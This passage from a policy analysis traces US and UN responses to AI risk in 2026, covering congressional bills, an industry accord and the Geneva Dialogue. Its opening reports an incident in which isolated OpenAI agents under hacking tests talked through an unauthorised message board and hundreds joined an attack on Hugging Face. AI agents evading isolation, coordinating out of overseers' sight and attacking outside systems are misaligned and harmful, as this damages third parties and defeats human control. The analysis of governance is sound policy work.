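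In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR investigated the incident in August and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. A senator could understand that this was a problem without a forecast or theory to explain it.

But the rush in Congress came several weeks later, after a warning from a former Anthropic researcher. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had left the company after four months and given up his shares, wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed. Dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). On 12 September Anthropic's chief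 executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed him.

Some people questioned the messengers' motives more than their evidence. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that Senator Ted Cruz and the White House adviser David Sacks shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that support liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Cruz also called the danger "scary stuff" on television the same week. A senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

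On 14 September, President Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush legislation on AI.

Members of Congress drew quite different lessons from the summer's events, as their proposals show.

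| Proposal | Problem it addresses | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Developers who might ignore serious risks | Outside assessments, and power to suspend development if a catastrophe is imminent |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Systems that people cannot stop | A duty to keep a means of shutting them down |
| Ban on superintelligence, announced in September | AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | A permanent ban on building it |
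| Stop Rogue AI Act, announced in September | Agents that attack without people noticing | Federal guidelines on tracking and monitoring agents |
| Senator Klobuchar's draft, September | Nuclear and biological threats | Testing with government experts |

The break-in cannot explain all of these bills. Sponsors introduced the first two on 23 July, and at least the FRONTIER Act, which would create a new regulator, must have taken considerable earlier work. The Stop Rogue AI Act is more clearly linked to the break-in, which its sponsors cited when they announced the bill. Senator Josh Hawley also opened an inquiry into the incident.

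In September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) says the accord relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, but leaves room for later regulation. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

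By early December none of the bills had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three leading proposals, including a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. But AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law, and lawmakers had not settled whether federal rules should override state ones.

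Several things besides framing explain the delay. When Coxon spoke out, the House had only four days of business left before the November elections. Republican leaders controlled both chambers and showed little interest in a broad law. Technology companies were spending heavily on lobbying and campaigns, and even those that welcomed regulation disagreed about what it should require. Some of these obstacles will weaken when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could still veto a bill.

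Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, told the Wall Street Journal that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. Bengio's testimony and the April roundtable suggest that many had not been listening. The reports may still have helped, since staff who had read them would have understood the break-in more quickly, but nobody has traced such an effect. Public opinion probably mattered too, as 64% of Americans in a poll that September thought AI was developing too fast.

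### The UN Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026, the same month the UN panel published its preliminary report. Bengio and Ressa presented the panel's main finding, that AI was outpacing efforts to measure and govern it. Critics disputed the report's definitions and priorities.

The Dialogue could discuss this finding but not act on it, because it cannot adopt binding rules and its formal product is a summary by its co-chairs. The report could therefore influence what governments discussed in Geneva, but any decision to regulate AI would have to come later, from the governments themselves. The report had also appeared too late for most delegations to revise their positions carefully.

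Even the subjects that delegates discussed are weak evidence of the report's influence. If they spent much of their time on the gap between rich and poor countries, they were following the 2025 resolution as much as the report, and governments adopted that resolution before the panel had any members. The resolution also settled some disputes over framing in advance by limiting what the panel could cover and recommend.

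### Why the responses differed

The number of people who had to agree explains how quickly governments acted better than the strength of the evidence does. A few minor software flaws led to an export order within days, while two long international reports led to no federal law. Lutnick could issue the order himself. California needed the agreement of its legislature and a governor who had already blocked one bill. A federal law needs both chambers of Congress and usually the president. The UN had given the Dialogue no decisions to make.

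Disputes over framing also had different effects. In California, the demand for better evidence delayed a law by a year and shifted its aim from preventing harm to disclosing risks. Anthropic and the Commerce Department disagreed about what the Amazon finding meant, but this did not delay the order, because Lutnick did not need the company's consent. It mattered later, when the two sides had to agree on terms for ending the suspension.

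It is harder to tell how much contested framing mattered in Congress. Lawmakers responded to the same attack with proposals ranging from monitoring guidelines to a permanent ban, and their different definitions of the problem made it harder to unite behind one bill. But even if they had all agreed on the FRONTIER Act in September, the House would have had only four days to pass it, under a Speaker who did not want to hurry and a president who had called the main fear a hoax. Framing was probably not the biggest obstacle that month, though it may become so in 2027.

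The Hugging Face attack explains the timing of the proposals in Congress better than any report does, although it did not determine their content. It fits Kingdon's idea of a focusing event. SB 53 passed without a comparable disaster, probably in part because Newsom had asked for the California report and had said publicly that he would support a law based on evidence, so ignoring the report would have been awkward. Nobody in Congress had made a similar promise about the International AI Safety Report.

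Interests mattered in every case, but not always as expected. Trade groups helped remove the audits from SB 53, while Anthropic supported the bill. In September 2026 the heads of the leading companies asked for a slowdown that could cost them money, and Trump treated this as a reason for suspicion. People usually find a warning more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest, but only if they believe that it does. If they think a company wants rules that would hurt its smaller competitors, they see the same warning as lobbying.
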